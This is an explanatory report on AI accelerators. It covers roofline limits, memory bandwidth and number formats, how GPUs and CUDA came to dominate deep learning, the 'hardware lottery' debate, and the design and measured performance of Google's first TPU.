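# TPUs and custom AI chips as alternatives to Nvidia GPUs, and whether settled model designs lead to specialised hardware

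## What an AI chip has to do

An AI accelerator is a processor that takes over the heavy numerical work of a neural network from a computer's main processor, the CPU. Most accelerators in use are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia, the largest maker, first sold for drawing video-game images. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, cite an estimate that GPUs still bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue. Google designs an alternative, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon, Microsoft and a number of start-ups have also designed custom chips. A custom chip can't run as wide a range of programs as a GPU, but it should run neural networks with less energy or at lower cost. Designing one is risky because models may change before it is deployed. An accelerator takes two to three years to get from design to deployment, according to *Google's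 Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, by Google engineers Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026).

### Weights, tokens and matrix products

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them, arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. Each layer of the network multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix, so that each output is the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. Every weight therefore requires one multiplication and one addition, and the research group Epoch AI, in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, estimates that one pass through a network takes about two operations per weight. Matrix multiplications make up nearly all of the arithmetic, with some simpler steps between them.

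Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and English text averages about 0.75 words per token, according to *KV Cache Sizing* by the storage company MinIO.

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of identical layers (80 in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3), each with two parts. The first, attention, computes three short lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and adds up their values, with the best matches counting most. This lets the model connect a pronoun to the name it refers to. The second part, the feed-forward network, handles each token separately and holds about two-thirds of the weights. A dense model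 uses every weight for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights per token.

### Training, prefill and decode

Training sets the weights. The computer runs text through the model, compares the predicted next token with the real one, then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per weight for each training token, two on the way forward and four on the way back. Using this rule, Patel and Singh estimate that training the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, released in November 2025, peaks at 2,307 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic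 common in training. At that speed, one chip would need about 87 years. A full installation of 9,216 chips would need three and a half days, though no real run sustains peak speed. Training therefore needs thousands of chips with fast links between them. Because no user is waiting for an answer, operators can feed in text in batches as large as they like.

Inference, the running of a finished model, has two phases. In prefill the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a "KV cache" so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them at every step. This cache grows with every token.

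Ma and Patterson (2026) write in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that prefill is similar to training and usually limited by arithmetic speed, while decode is limited by memory speed. They add that operators often run the two on different servers.

### The roofline

Three things limit the speed of a chip. Its arithmetic rate is the number of operations per second that its multipliers and adders can perform. Its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that it can move between memory and those units. The third is power, the energy it can draw and then get rid of as heat. The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson introduced in 2009, combines the first two:

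attainable rate = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a calculation does with each byte the chip fetches. If that number is low, the multipliers run out of data and stand idle, however many there are. The roofline model, which plots a chip's attainable speed against operations per byte, is named after the shape of its graph, a slope that meets a flat ceiling.

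To produce one token for one user, Ironwood must read all the weights of a dense model from memory. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. Jouppi and colleagues give the chip's memory bandwidth as 7,300 gigabytes per second, so each read takes 9.6 milliseconds and a single stream cannot run faster than about 104 tokens per second. (Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* specification gives 7,380 gigabytes per second, which changes little.) The arithmetic takes two operations per weight, or 140 billion per token. At the peak rate Jouppi and colleagues give, 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the chip could do this about 33,000 times a second. With one user, it therefore uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

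The remedy is to serve many users in the same pass. The chip fetches a weight once and applies it to each user's current token before discarding it, so each extra user adds two operations per byte without using more bandwidth. Adding users stops helping at 632 operations per byte, or about 316 users.

| Users sharing each pass | Operations per byte | Share of peak arithmetic | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
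|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3% | 104 | 104 |
| 32 | 64 | 10% | 104 | 3,340 |
| 316 | 632 | 100% | 104 | 33,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 33 | 33,000 |

Beyond 316 users, total output stops growing and each user's stream slows down. The threshold is similar on other chips. *All About Rooflines*, from How To Scale Your Model (2025), an online textbook by Google DeepMind engineers, gives about 240 tokens for an earlier TPU and 298 for Nvidia's H100 GPU. Prefill easily exceeds the threshold because tokens from a single prompt can share a pass just as tokens from different users can. With an 8,000-token prompt, the chip does 16,000 operations for each byte of weights, so the arithmetic determines how long prefill takes, about a quarter of a second at Ironwood's peak speed.

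The example leaves out the stored attention data, or KV cache. Users can share the weights, but each needs a separate KV cache, as the Belgian chip-research centre imec points out in *What is your GPU*. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, *How To Scale Your Model* estimates about 160 kilobytes per token at one byte per number, so a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up 1.3 gigabytes. Once the weights are loaded, Ironwood's 206 gigabytes of memory have room for about 100 such conversations, well short of the example's 316. At every step the chip must read the weights and all the caches, which takes 28 milliseconds. Each user therefore gets about 35 tokens per second and the chip produces about 3,600 in total, 11% of what its arithmetic speed would allow. The cache grows with larger models and longer conversations. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) gives its size for the 405-billion-weight Llama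 as 15.75 gigabytes for one user with 64,000 tokens of context and 504 gigabytes for 32 users.

### HBM and SRAM

The memory in these calculations is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of ordinary memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor, with over a thousand data connections per stack. Ironwood has eight stacks. An HBM3E stack can deliver up to 1,254 gigabytes per second, against 51 for a standard DDR5 server module, but it costs far more to make. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. As this gap widens, a chip has to serve more users per pass to keep its arithmetic units busy.

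Static random-access memory (SRAM) sits on the processor itself. On Google's TPUs it feeds the matrix units about 22 times as fast as HBM does, according to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, and a calculation that runs entirely from SRAM needs only about 20 tokens per pass to keep the chip fully busy, instead of 240 or more. But Ironwood has only 128 mebibytes of it, so holding the example's 70 gigabytes in SRAM alone would take over 500 chips. In practice, the chip copies a block of weights from HBM into SRAM, multiplies with it, and overwrites it with the next block.

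### Number formats

Using fewer bits per number helps with both halves of the roofline, because the chip moves fewer bytes and can use smaller multipliers. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with exponent bits that set the range and fraction bits that set the precision. The traditional 32-bit format, FP32, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. FP16 cuts these to 5 and 10. Google's BF16 keeps the 8 exponent bits but only 7 fraction bits, because the company's engineers found that neural networks need range more than precision. FP8 halves the size again, and Ironwood does exactly twice as many FP8 operations per second as BF16 ones. FP4 has only sixteen possible values.

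The savings come with a risk to accuracy. Patel and Singh report that in models above roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few intermediate results are about a hundred times larger than the rest, and that plain 8-bit rounding then seriously reduces accuracy. Software avoids this by giving each group of numbers its own scale, or by keeping the outliers in a longer format.

Formats also make speed figures easy to misread. A chip that doubles its headline rate by moving from FP8 to FP4 has not become twice as fast at the same work. How To Scale Your Model also notes that Nvidia's specified BF16 rate for the H100, 1,979 trillion operations per second, applies only when half of the weights are zeros in a set pattern, and that the ordinary rate is half that.

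### Where the energy goes

For decades smaller transistors also ran at lower voltage, so a chip could hold more of them without getting hotter. That stopped around 2004. Horowitz (2014) argued that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on performance, and that further progress would need specialised engines. His energy figures, for 45-nanometre chips, are still the usual starting point. Reading 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a floating-point operation on the chip takes a few. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 5 picojoules for each bit read from memory and 0.15 for a 16-bit operation, so fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 500 operations on it. HBM uses somewhat less energy. Ma and Patterson list a stack that moves 1,638 gigabytes per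 second on 40 watts, or about 3 picojoules per bit.

Google does not publish Ironwood's power draw. XPU.pub estimates about 1 kilowatt per chip, based on Google's statement that 9,216 of them need nearly 10 megawatts. At 4,614 trillion operations per second, a kilowatt allows 0.22 picojoules per operation, including everything else the chip does. Reading one byte from HBM takes about 24 picojoules. Ironwood can therefore get near its peak within that power only if each byte it fetches serves hundreds of operations, so sharing passes between users saves energy as well as time.

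Overhead also arises inside the chip. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) uses Horowitz's data to show that a CPU spends most of the energy of a matrix product on working out the next instruction and moving numbers in and out of small on-chip stores. Google's TPUs, whose design Jouppi led, reduce this overhead with a systolic array, a large grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. By his figures, the grid uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the overhead per operation more than tenfold.

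### From flexible to fixed

Chip designers can remove more of this overhead by giving up flexibility. A CPU runs any program but spends most of its energy on control. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different data, so it does far more arithmetic per joule and still runs almost any program that splits into parallel pieces. A TPU removes still more of the overhead. In one recent design, a single control unit directs 2,048 arithmetic units and four matrix grids, and the compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip, plans data movement in advance. How To Scale Your Model describes this high ratio of arithmetic units to control units as a source of efficiency and the reason TPUs cope poorly with programs whose next step depends on the data.

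Some start-ups, including Etched, specialise further and design chips only for transformers. The most specialised chip would have the weights of one model built into its circuits, so it would never have to fetch them from memory, but it could not run any other model.

*Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) describes a problem with more rigid designs. When a model includes an operation that the chip lacks, such as a new variant of attention, the work goes back to the host computer's processor, and the extra traffic cancels the savings. Removing control logic makes arithmetic more efficient, which helps training and prefill. But decode is limited by memory bandwidth, and a TPU gets its bandwidth from the same kind of HBM as a GPU. A more specialised chip speeds up decode only if it also changes where the weights and the stored attention data are kept.

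## 2006 to 2015: why deep learning grew up on GPUs

The first GPUs, such as Nvidia's GeForce 256 (1999), drew three-dimensional game scenes with a fixed sequence of circuits that programmers could adjust but not reprogram. As games grew more elaborate, developers wanted effects that those circuits couldn't produce. Nvidia made one stage of the sequence programmable in 2001 and another in 2002, according to *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (2021), a history by Dally, Keckler and Kirk, who have all worked for the company.

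Scientists soon wanted to use these chips for their fast arithmetic. A GeForce 6 peaked at 108 billion operations per second, while a CPU of the same period reached 8 billion. But the chip accepted only graphics work, so a physicist had to express a calculation as a drawing task. The input went in as surface textures, the program told the chip to draw triangles, and the answer came out as the colours of pixels.

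### CUDA

In 2004 Nvidia hired Ian Buck, the main developer of Brook, a programming language that hid much of the work of presenting calculations as graphics operations. He and his colleagues developed CUDA, which lets programmers write ordinary C code for a GPU. Nvidia unveiled it in November 2006 and released it the next year. NVIDIA (2006) promised speeds up to 100 times those of traditional methods in its launch announcement. The first CUDA chips went into the GeForce 8800 graphics cards, which cost $599 and $449 and were aimed first at hardcore gamers, according to the Associated Press report *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006).

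*Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, Buck and colleagues, 2008) explains how CUDA works. The programmer writes a function for a single thread and states how many threads to start. To scale a long list of numbers and add it to another list, for example, each thread handles one position in the lists. The chip runs threads in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. If threads in a group take different branches of the program, the chip runs the branches one after the other, which takes longer but still gives the right answer. GPUs of the time could hold between 768 and 12,288 threads at once, and the same program ran on all of these GPUs without changes. A researcher could therefore try a new kind of neural network layer by writing a short function.

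The chip in the GeForce 8800 was also well balanced for matrix products. It could do at most 346 billion operations per second and read 86 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it needed about four operations per byte read to reach its peak speed, compared with 632 for Ironwood. With four-byte weights, processing about eight training examples together was enough, in principle, to reach that peak.

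### The first large speed-ups

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), the Stanford researchers Raina, Madhavan and Ng used GPUs to train two kinds of model that were popular at the time. A deep belief network is a stack of layers that learns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Sparse coding describes each input as a combination of a few building blocks, such as pen strokes in handwriting. The networks in the papers they surveyed had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights, and they wanted to train one with 100 million.

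They used a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores and one gigabyte of memory, and compared it with a dual-core CPU running highly optimised software. Copying data to the card was the main obstacle. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and the arithmetic accounted for only 0.5% of that. So they kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches. The times below are for one layer of a deep belief network to process a million examples.

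| Weights in the layer | Two CPU cores | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9× |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2× |
| 36.9 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0× |
| 45.1 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6× |

Raina and colleagues attribute the rising speed-up to large matrices, which give the GPU more work to do in parallel. Judging by their figures, the CPU's slowdown on larger networks seems to have mattered at least as much. Between the second and third rows, the number of weights grew ninefold and the GPU's time about sevenfold, but the CPU's time grew 31-fold. The CPU baseline was also modest, with only two cores. On the largest layers, the second core nearly doubled the CPU's speed, so an eight-core server might have cut the widest gap to about 18-fold.

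Sparse coding sped up less, by 5 to 15 times, and only after the researchers replaced the usual algorithm with one that let each thread adjust a single number. The training time for a four-layer network with about 100 million weights fell from several weeks to around a day.

### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network, AlexNet, had five convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image and reuse them at every position, followed by three ordinary fully connected layers. It had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. Training took five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards. (Dally and colleagues say two weeks, but the shorter time is the team's own figure.)

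The competition counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's top five guesses. The Toronto entry was wrong 15.3% of the time and the runner-up 26.2%. The Toronto entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network was wrong on only about 18% of the validation images, still far better than the runner-up. According to Dally and colleagues, the margin was so large that computer vision researchers mostly stopped designing feature detectors by hand and turned to neural networks.

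GPUs also made the work affordable. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* described scaling up with GPUs as an alternative to scaling out over a large cluster. Sara Hooker, whose essay on hardware and research comes up below, says two CPU cores and four GPUs matched Google's result, while Dally and colleagues say it took 48 GPUs. A university laboratory could afford either GPU system, but not 16,000 CPU cores.

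### Why flexibility was worth more than efficiency

By 2012, engineers had been building neural network chips for over twenty years without commercial success. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) attributes this to the cost of repeatedly making custom silicon for a field with no consumer market. Hooker puts the cost of a next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million and says that a chip pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Gamers had already covered that cost for GPUs. Researchers bought the same cards at the same prices, and many students already owned one.

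Teaching and software then made the cards easier to program. Nvidia paid for CUDA teaching centres at many universities, and its chief scientist, David Kirk, helped to create a course at the University of Illinois that led to a standard textbook. Numerical libraries supplied fast versions of common operations such as matrix products, and from 2014 cuDNN did the same for neural network layers. Researchers could use these libraries for the standard parts of a model and write custom functions only for the new parts.

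Models were also changing quickly, which gave researchers another reason to prefer a programmable chip. Neither of the models that Raina and colleagues sped up in 2009 won the 2012 competition. If a company had started designing a chip with circuits for AlexNet's sequence of layers in autumn 2012, the chip would have suited neither the 2014 winner nor the 2015 winner. Design and deployment took two to three years, so it would have arrived between late 2014 and late 2015. Google's GoogLeNet, which won in 2014, had 22 layers and about a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet, because it dropped the large fully connected layers that held over 90% of AlexNet's weights. Microsoft's 2015 winner had 152 layers, with connections that skipped over layers and a normalisation step that had not been published in 2012.

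The argument is weaker against a less specialised design. All of these networks spent most of their arithmetic on matrix products or on convolutions, which software can rewrite as matrix products. A chip that built only that operation into hardware and left the rest to software could have run them all, and Google set out to build such a chip in 2013. The small number of buyers probably held others back more than the pace of change did.

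### What programmability costs in energy

General-purpose chips use extra energy to stay flexible. Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues measured how much in *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (2011). They chose one task, compressing high-definition video in the H.264 format, because companies already sold ASICs for it that could serve as a benchmark. They started with a chip with four general-purpose processors, customised it step by step, and recorded the energy it used at each step.

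| Design | Energy compared with the ASIC |
|---|---|
| Four general-purpose processors | 500× |
| With wide parallel units like those in GPUs | 50× |
| With instructions built for each part of the algorithm | 3× |

The first design used about 140 picojoules per instruction, of which the arithmetic took a few tenths of a picojoule. The rest went to fetching and decoding the instruction, control, and moving data. Removing the instruction fetch alone would have improved efficiency by less than a third. Parallel units spread the overhead over more than ten operations at a time, but it still took up about 90% of the energy.

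Closing most of the remaining gap took hardware that did hundreds of operations per instruction. For example, one stage of video compression searches the previous frame for the best match to a block of pixels. The researchers built a grid for this that compares 256 pixels in one step. Its own storage shifts the whole image sideways or up and down without rereading it. They needed two or three such units for every stage of the algorithm, which they describe as significant work.

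The 50-fold gap overstates what deep learning lost by using GPUs in 2012, because video compression uses short whole numbers, which take very little energy to add, while AlexNet used 32-bit floating-point numbers. Hameed and colleagues note that floating-point operations take about ten times as much energy, so the same overhead is a smaller share of the total. They estimate that a processor with ten floating-point units side by side is already close to the best possible efficiency for floating-point work. They also expected programmers to convert floating-point programs to short whole numbers to save energy, which would make the overhead a large share again. Neural network developers later did this for inference.

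Energy was a minor expense for a research group. Nvidia rated the GTX 580 at 244 watts, so two of them running for six days use about 70 kilowatt-hours, which cost around $8 at US household prices. A chip ten times as efficient would have saved about $7 per AlexNet training run. Energy costs matter more to a company that runs a finished network for millions of users every day.

### The hardware lottery

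Hooker, who wrote her essay while working at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her earliest example is Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not make the parts precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered its main ideas a century later, once they had the electronics to try them.

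Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had invented backpropagation, which is used to adjust a network's weights, by the 1960s and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989. But CPUs are poorly suited to matrix products, because they handle instructions largely one at a time and fetch data through a narrow channel. Most parallel computers of the 1980s, such as the Connection Machine, were better suited to logic programs in LISP and Prolog, the languages that fitted the rule-based AI of the day. Hooker thinks rule-based AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted the existing tools. Neural networks were held back until researchers repurposed GPUs, which were made for video games.

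This is convincing as a claim about timing. The basic methods had existed for over twenty years before the 2012 result, and the 2009 speed-ups cut training time from weeks to a day.

Some evidence suggests that GPUs also influenced which kinds of network succeeded, though this is harder to establish. Raina and colleagues measured convolution on their GPU at over 100 times the speed of ordinary CPU code, but a similar network with separate weights for every patch of the image ran only about ten times faster than on a CPU. (The CPU code in the two comparisons differed, so the ratio is rough.) AlexNet's designers limited its size to fit the GPUs' memory and split it into two halves, one per GPU, that exchanged data only at certain layers. Hooker also cites a 2019 paper by Barham and Isard on capsule networks, an image-recognition design that tries to track how parts of an object fit together,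 which run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer as easier to train in parallel than recurrent networks, which have to read a text one token after another.

But a GPU speed-up was not enough to make an idea win. Researchers abandoned both deep belief networks and sparse coding within a few years, despite the speed-ups of 2009. Convolutional networks are also older than GPUs, and they won an open contest on accuracy. To show that they won a hardware lottery, someone would have to name a better idea that lost for lack of suitable hardware. Hooker concedes that this is difficult, because nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different machines. Her best candidate is capsule networks, but nobody knows whether they would have beaten ordinary networks on suitable chips.

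A deeper objection is that engineers designing a chip for neural networks would probably have favoured large matrix products even if games had never created a market for GPUs. Memory reads use so much energy on any silicon chip that calculations which reuse each fetched number many times, as matrix products do, use less energy than those that don't. Hooker's answer is that the brain learns by quite different means and runs on about as much energy as an electric shaver. This suggests that other hardware and algorithms are possible, but it doesn't identify an algorithm that GPUs held back.

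*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on the history of language research, argues in reply to Hooker that researchers can also shape hardware, by writing algorithms and software for new kinds of chip before those chips are common. Nvidia adapted its GPUs to neural networks in 2017, adding matrix units because these networks had become the main work of important customers.

GPUs seem to have favoured a broad class of models, those built from large parallel matrix products, without deciding which model in that class would win. More specialised chips could narrow that choice. Hooker warned in 2020 that they would make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this warning to language models, though it offers no measurements. It suggests that chips built for transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage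 in steps instead of writing it token by token. If the warning is right, a settled architecture is partly a result of specialised hardware as well as a reason to build it, because each new transformer chip makes the alternatives relatively more expensive to test.

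## 2013 to 2017: the first TPU

Google's engineers began discussing GPUs and custom chips for their data centres in 2006. They decided against both, because only a few programs would benefit and those could run almost free on spare CPUs. They changed their minds over speech recognition. In 2013 they estimated that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks running on CPUs processed the speech. A member of the group called the estimate "back-of-the-napkin math" (quoted in Gartenberg, 2024, *TPU transformation*).

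*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google then bought GPUs for training and started a high-priority project to build its own inference chip, with a target of ten times the performance of GPUs for the same cost. The team began with FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, but dropped them because they were slower than GPUs. Microsoft put FPGAs in its data centres around the time Google deployed the TPU. Microsoft's chip had 3,926 multipliers running at 200 megahertz, compared with the TPU's 65,536 at 700 megahertz. Programmers also had to write long programs in a hardware-design language to get the best speed from Microsoft's chip.

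Google designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months, about half the usual time. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) quotes Norman Jouppi, who led the design, as saying that he was still hiring while the team worked on the chip, and that the first silicon shipped without any fixes. To save time, the engineers put the TPU on a card that plugs into an existing server, and had the server's CPU send its instructions so that the chip didn't need circuits to fetch them. They also used ordinary DDR3 memory, and left out most power-saving features and any means of skipping multiplications by zero.

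### Eight-bit arithmetic

In 2013 nearly everyone trained neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, but a finished network usually works well enough with 8-bit whole numbers. To convert it, software finds the smallest and largest values in a group of numbers, divides that range into 256 steps, and rounds each number to the nearest step. This shrank Google's image-recognition model Inception from 91 to 23 megabytes.

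The saving inside the chip was larger. Multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication. Adding them can take a thirteenth of the energy and a thirty-eighth of the area of a 16-bit floating-point addition. This let Google fit 65,536 multipliers on a chip no more than half the size of a server CPU. The Nvidia GPU in Google's comparison, the K80, had 2,496 per die, all 32-bit. Because the TPU relied on 8-bit whole numbers, it couldn't train models.

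### Inside the chip

The TPU has about a dozen instructions, of which five are the main ones. The first copies a batch of inputs from the server into the Unified Buffer, 24 mebibytes of SRAM that take up almost a third of the chip. The second fetches weights from 8 gibibytes of memory on the card, in square tiles of 256 by 256. The third multiplies the inputs by a tile in the matrix unit and adds the products into a separate store of 32-bit totals, which are long enough not to overflow. The fourth applies the layer's nonlinear function, for example by replacing every negative number with zero, and writes the results back to the Unified Buffer, where they become the inputs to the next layer. After the last layer, the fifth copies the answer to the server.

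A single 12-byte matrix instruction starts 13 million multiplications and as many additions for a batch of 200 inputs. Reading and decoding instructions therefore uses very little of the total energy.

Google also left out most of the machinery that makes CPUs fast. That machinery includes caches, small memories in which the hardware keeps data that the program may need again; branch prediction, which guesses which way a program will turn; and out-of-order execution, which rearranges instructions to fill waiting time. All of these take up space and energy. The TPU's control circuits cover 2% of the chip. The CPU features also help the average case more than the worst one, because a wrong guess wastes time. The TPU runs one program at a time in a fixed order, so engineers can work out in advance how long a model's prediction will take.

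### The systolic array

The matrix unit is a systolic array, a layout first proposed in the 1970s. Data leaves memory in a regular rhythm and passes through many processing cells before it returns, which Kung (1982), in *Why Systolic Architectures*, compares to the heart pumping blood.

In the TPU's version, each cell holds one weight, and inputs enter from the left. In every cycle, a cell multiplies its current input by its weight, adds the running total from above, and passes the input to the cell on its right and the new total to the cell below.

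For example, an array of four cells might hold the weights 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row, and receive two inputs, (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first number of each input enters the top row. The second enters the bottom row one cycle later, so that it arrives with the matching running total from the top row.

| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
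|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = 23 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = 31 | 10 + 6×4 = 34 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 14 + 8×4 = 46 |

The bottom row outputs (23, 34) for the first input and (31, 46) for the second. The array does eight multiplications with eight reads, one for each weight and one for each input number. A processor that fetched both numbers for every multiplication would need 16 reads. The array also stores each total only when it is finished.

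The saving in memory fetches grows with the size of the array. An array with 256 rows and columns needs about 117,000 fetches to process a batch of 200 inputs, some 225 times fewer than the 26 million needed to fetch the numbers separately for each multiplication. The array uses each input number in 256 multiplications and each weight in 200.

The drawback is that the first input takes 511 cycles, or 0.7 microseconds, to cross the full array. Each further input adds only one cycle, so a small batch wastes most of the array's capacity unless the next multiplication follows close behind. Google's software schedules multiplications this way. At full speed the array performs 92 trillion operations per second, counting multiplications and additions separately.

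### Six programs from Google's data centres

Jouppi and colleagues measured six programs that Google was running for its users, while most research on chips at the time relied on simulations of small test programs. The six represented 95% of the neural network inference in Google's data centres. Two were multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every layer is fully connected, and one was RankBrain, which helps rank search results. Two were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and one was part of Google Translate. Two were convolutional networks (CNNs), Inception and the Go program AlphaGo.

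"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" compared the TPU with two chips that Google had in its data centres in 2015, an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80. The K80 card has two dies, and the results are for one of them. The table gives the TPU's operations per second, excluding the time its server takes, and then its speed relative to the CPU and the K80, including that time.

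| Program | Share of TPUs in use, July 2016 | TPU operations per second (peak 92 trillion) | K80 speed vs CPU | TPU speed vs CPU | TPU speed vs K80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 61% with MLP1 | 12.3 trillion | 2.5× | 41.0× | 16.7× |
| MLP1 | | 9.7 trillion | 0.3× | 18.5× | 60.0× |
| LSTM0 | 29% with LSTM1 | 3.7 trillion | 0.4× | 3.5× | 8.0× |
| LSTM1 | | 2.8 trillion | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.0× |
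| CNN0 | 5% with CNN1 | 86.0 trillion | 1.6× | 40.3× | 25.4× |
| CNN1 | | 14.1 trillion | 2.7× | 71.0× | 26.3× |

Weighted by how much Google used each program, the TPU was on average 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the K80, the basis for Google's announced "15 to 30 times". The speedup varied widely by program. On LSTM1 the TPU was no faster than the K80 and barely faster than the CPU. On CNN1 it was 71 times as fast as the CPU, even though it reached only 15% of its peak performance.

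### The seven-millisecond limit

Part of the gap comes from a deadline set by MLP0's developers, who required 99% of requests to come back within 7 milliseconds, including time spent in the server. Larger batches keep a chip busier but make each user wait longer. The K80 could meet the deadline only with batches of 16, which limited it to 13,461 requests per second, 37% of its best rate. The TPU met the deadline with batches of 200 and handled 225,000 requests per second, 80% of its best rate.

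With batches of 64, the K80 narrowly missed the deadline, taking 8.3 milliseconds and handling 36,465 requests per second. If the developers had accepted 10 milliseconds, the TPU's lead on MLP0 would have fallen from 17-fold to about 8-fold. Developers chose these deadlines. LSTM1's developers asked for 10 milliseconds in 2014 and tightened the limit to 7 when they moved their program to the TPU. Still, the deadlines were requirements of real products, for which a chip that replies on time with large batches is more useful.

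### Starved of weights

The deadline also hurt the TPU because its memory was slow. At 34 gigabytes per second, a tile of 65,536 weights took about 1,350 cycles to arrive. The array used each tile for one cycle per input, so with a batch of 200 it worked for 200 cycles and then waited for the next tile. It should therefore have been busy about 15% of the time. For MLP0, Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.7%. In roofline terms, the TPU needed about 1,350 inputs per pass to reach its peak, more than four times as many as Ironwood.

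Google's designers had expected this and made room on the chip for batches of up to 2,048. In 2014 some at the company expected that most users of the chip would work offline, on jobs such as processing stored images, and that interactive services would collect bigger batches. But developers preferred quick replies. Memory bandwidth limited all four of the MLPs and LSTMs, which made up 90% of the work.

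The team then used a model of the chip, accurate to about 8%, to find what would have made it faster. Quadrupling the memory bandwidth made the six programs three times as fast on average. Quadrupling the clock speed did almost nothing for the MLPs and LSTMs. Enlarging the array to 512 by 512 slightly reduced performance, because larger tiles can leave more space empty, as can happen with any fixed grid. For example, LSTM1 uses 600 by 600 matrices, which take nine tiles on a 256-wide array and four on a 512-wide array. Much of the space in the four larger tiles is empty, and each takes four times as long to load, so the job takes 32 microseconds instead of 18.

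The TPU would have run Google's mix of programs about 3.2 times as fast, including server time, if it had used the K80's faster graphics memory, GDDR5. The change would have added about 10 watts per chip. The engineers say they would have needed more than 15 months to design the connection to this memory. Google's next TPU used high-bandwidth memory.

### Speed per watt

Google keeps its chip prices secret, so Jouppi and colleagues used performance per watt as a stand-in for cost. They divided measured speed by rated power, the most the equipment is designed to draw. In their headline figures, the TPU's performance per watt is 83 times the CPU's and 29 times the K80's, which they rounded to "30 to 80 times".

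These figures count only the power that the accelerators add to a server. A server with four TPUs is rated at 861 watts, and the server itself accounts for 504 of them, which leaves 89 watts per TPU. The same subtraction gives 167 watts per K80 die. Counting the server's own power as well cuts the TPU's lead to 34 times over the CPU and 16 times over the K80. Including it seems right, since the server has to work to keep the TPUs supplied. When four TPUs ran CNN0 at full load, their server drew 69% of its full power.

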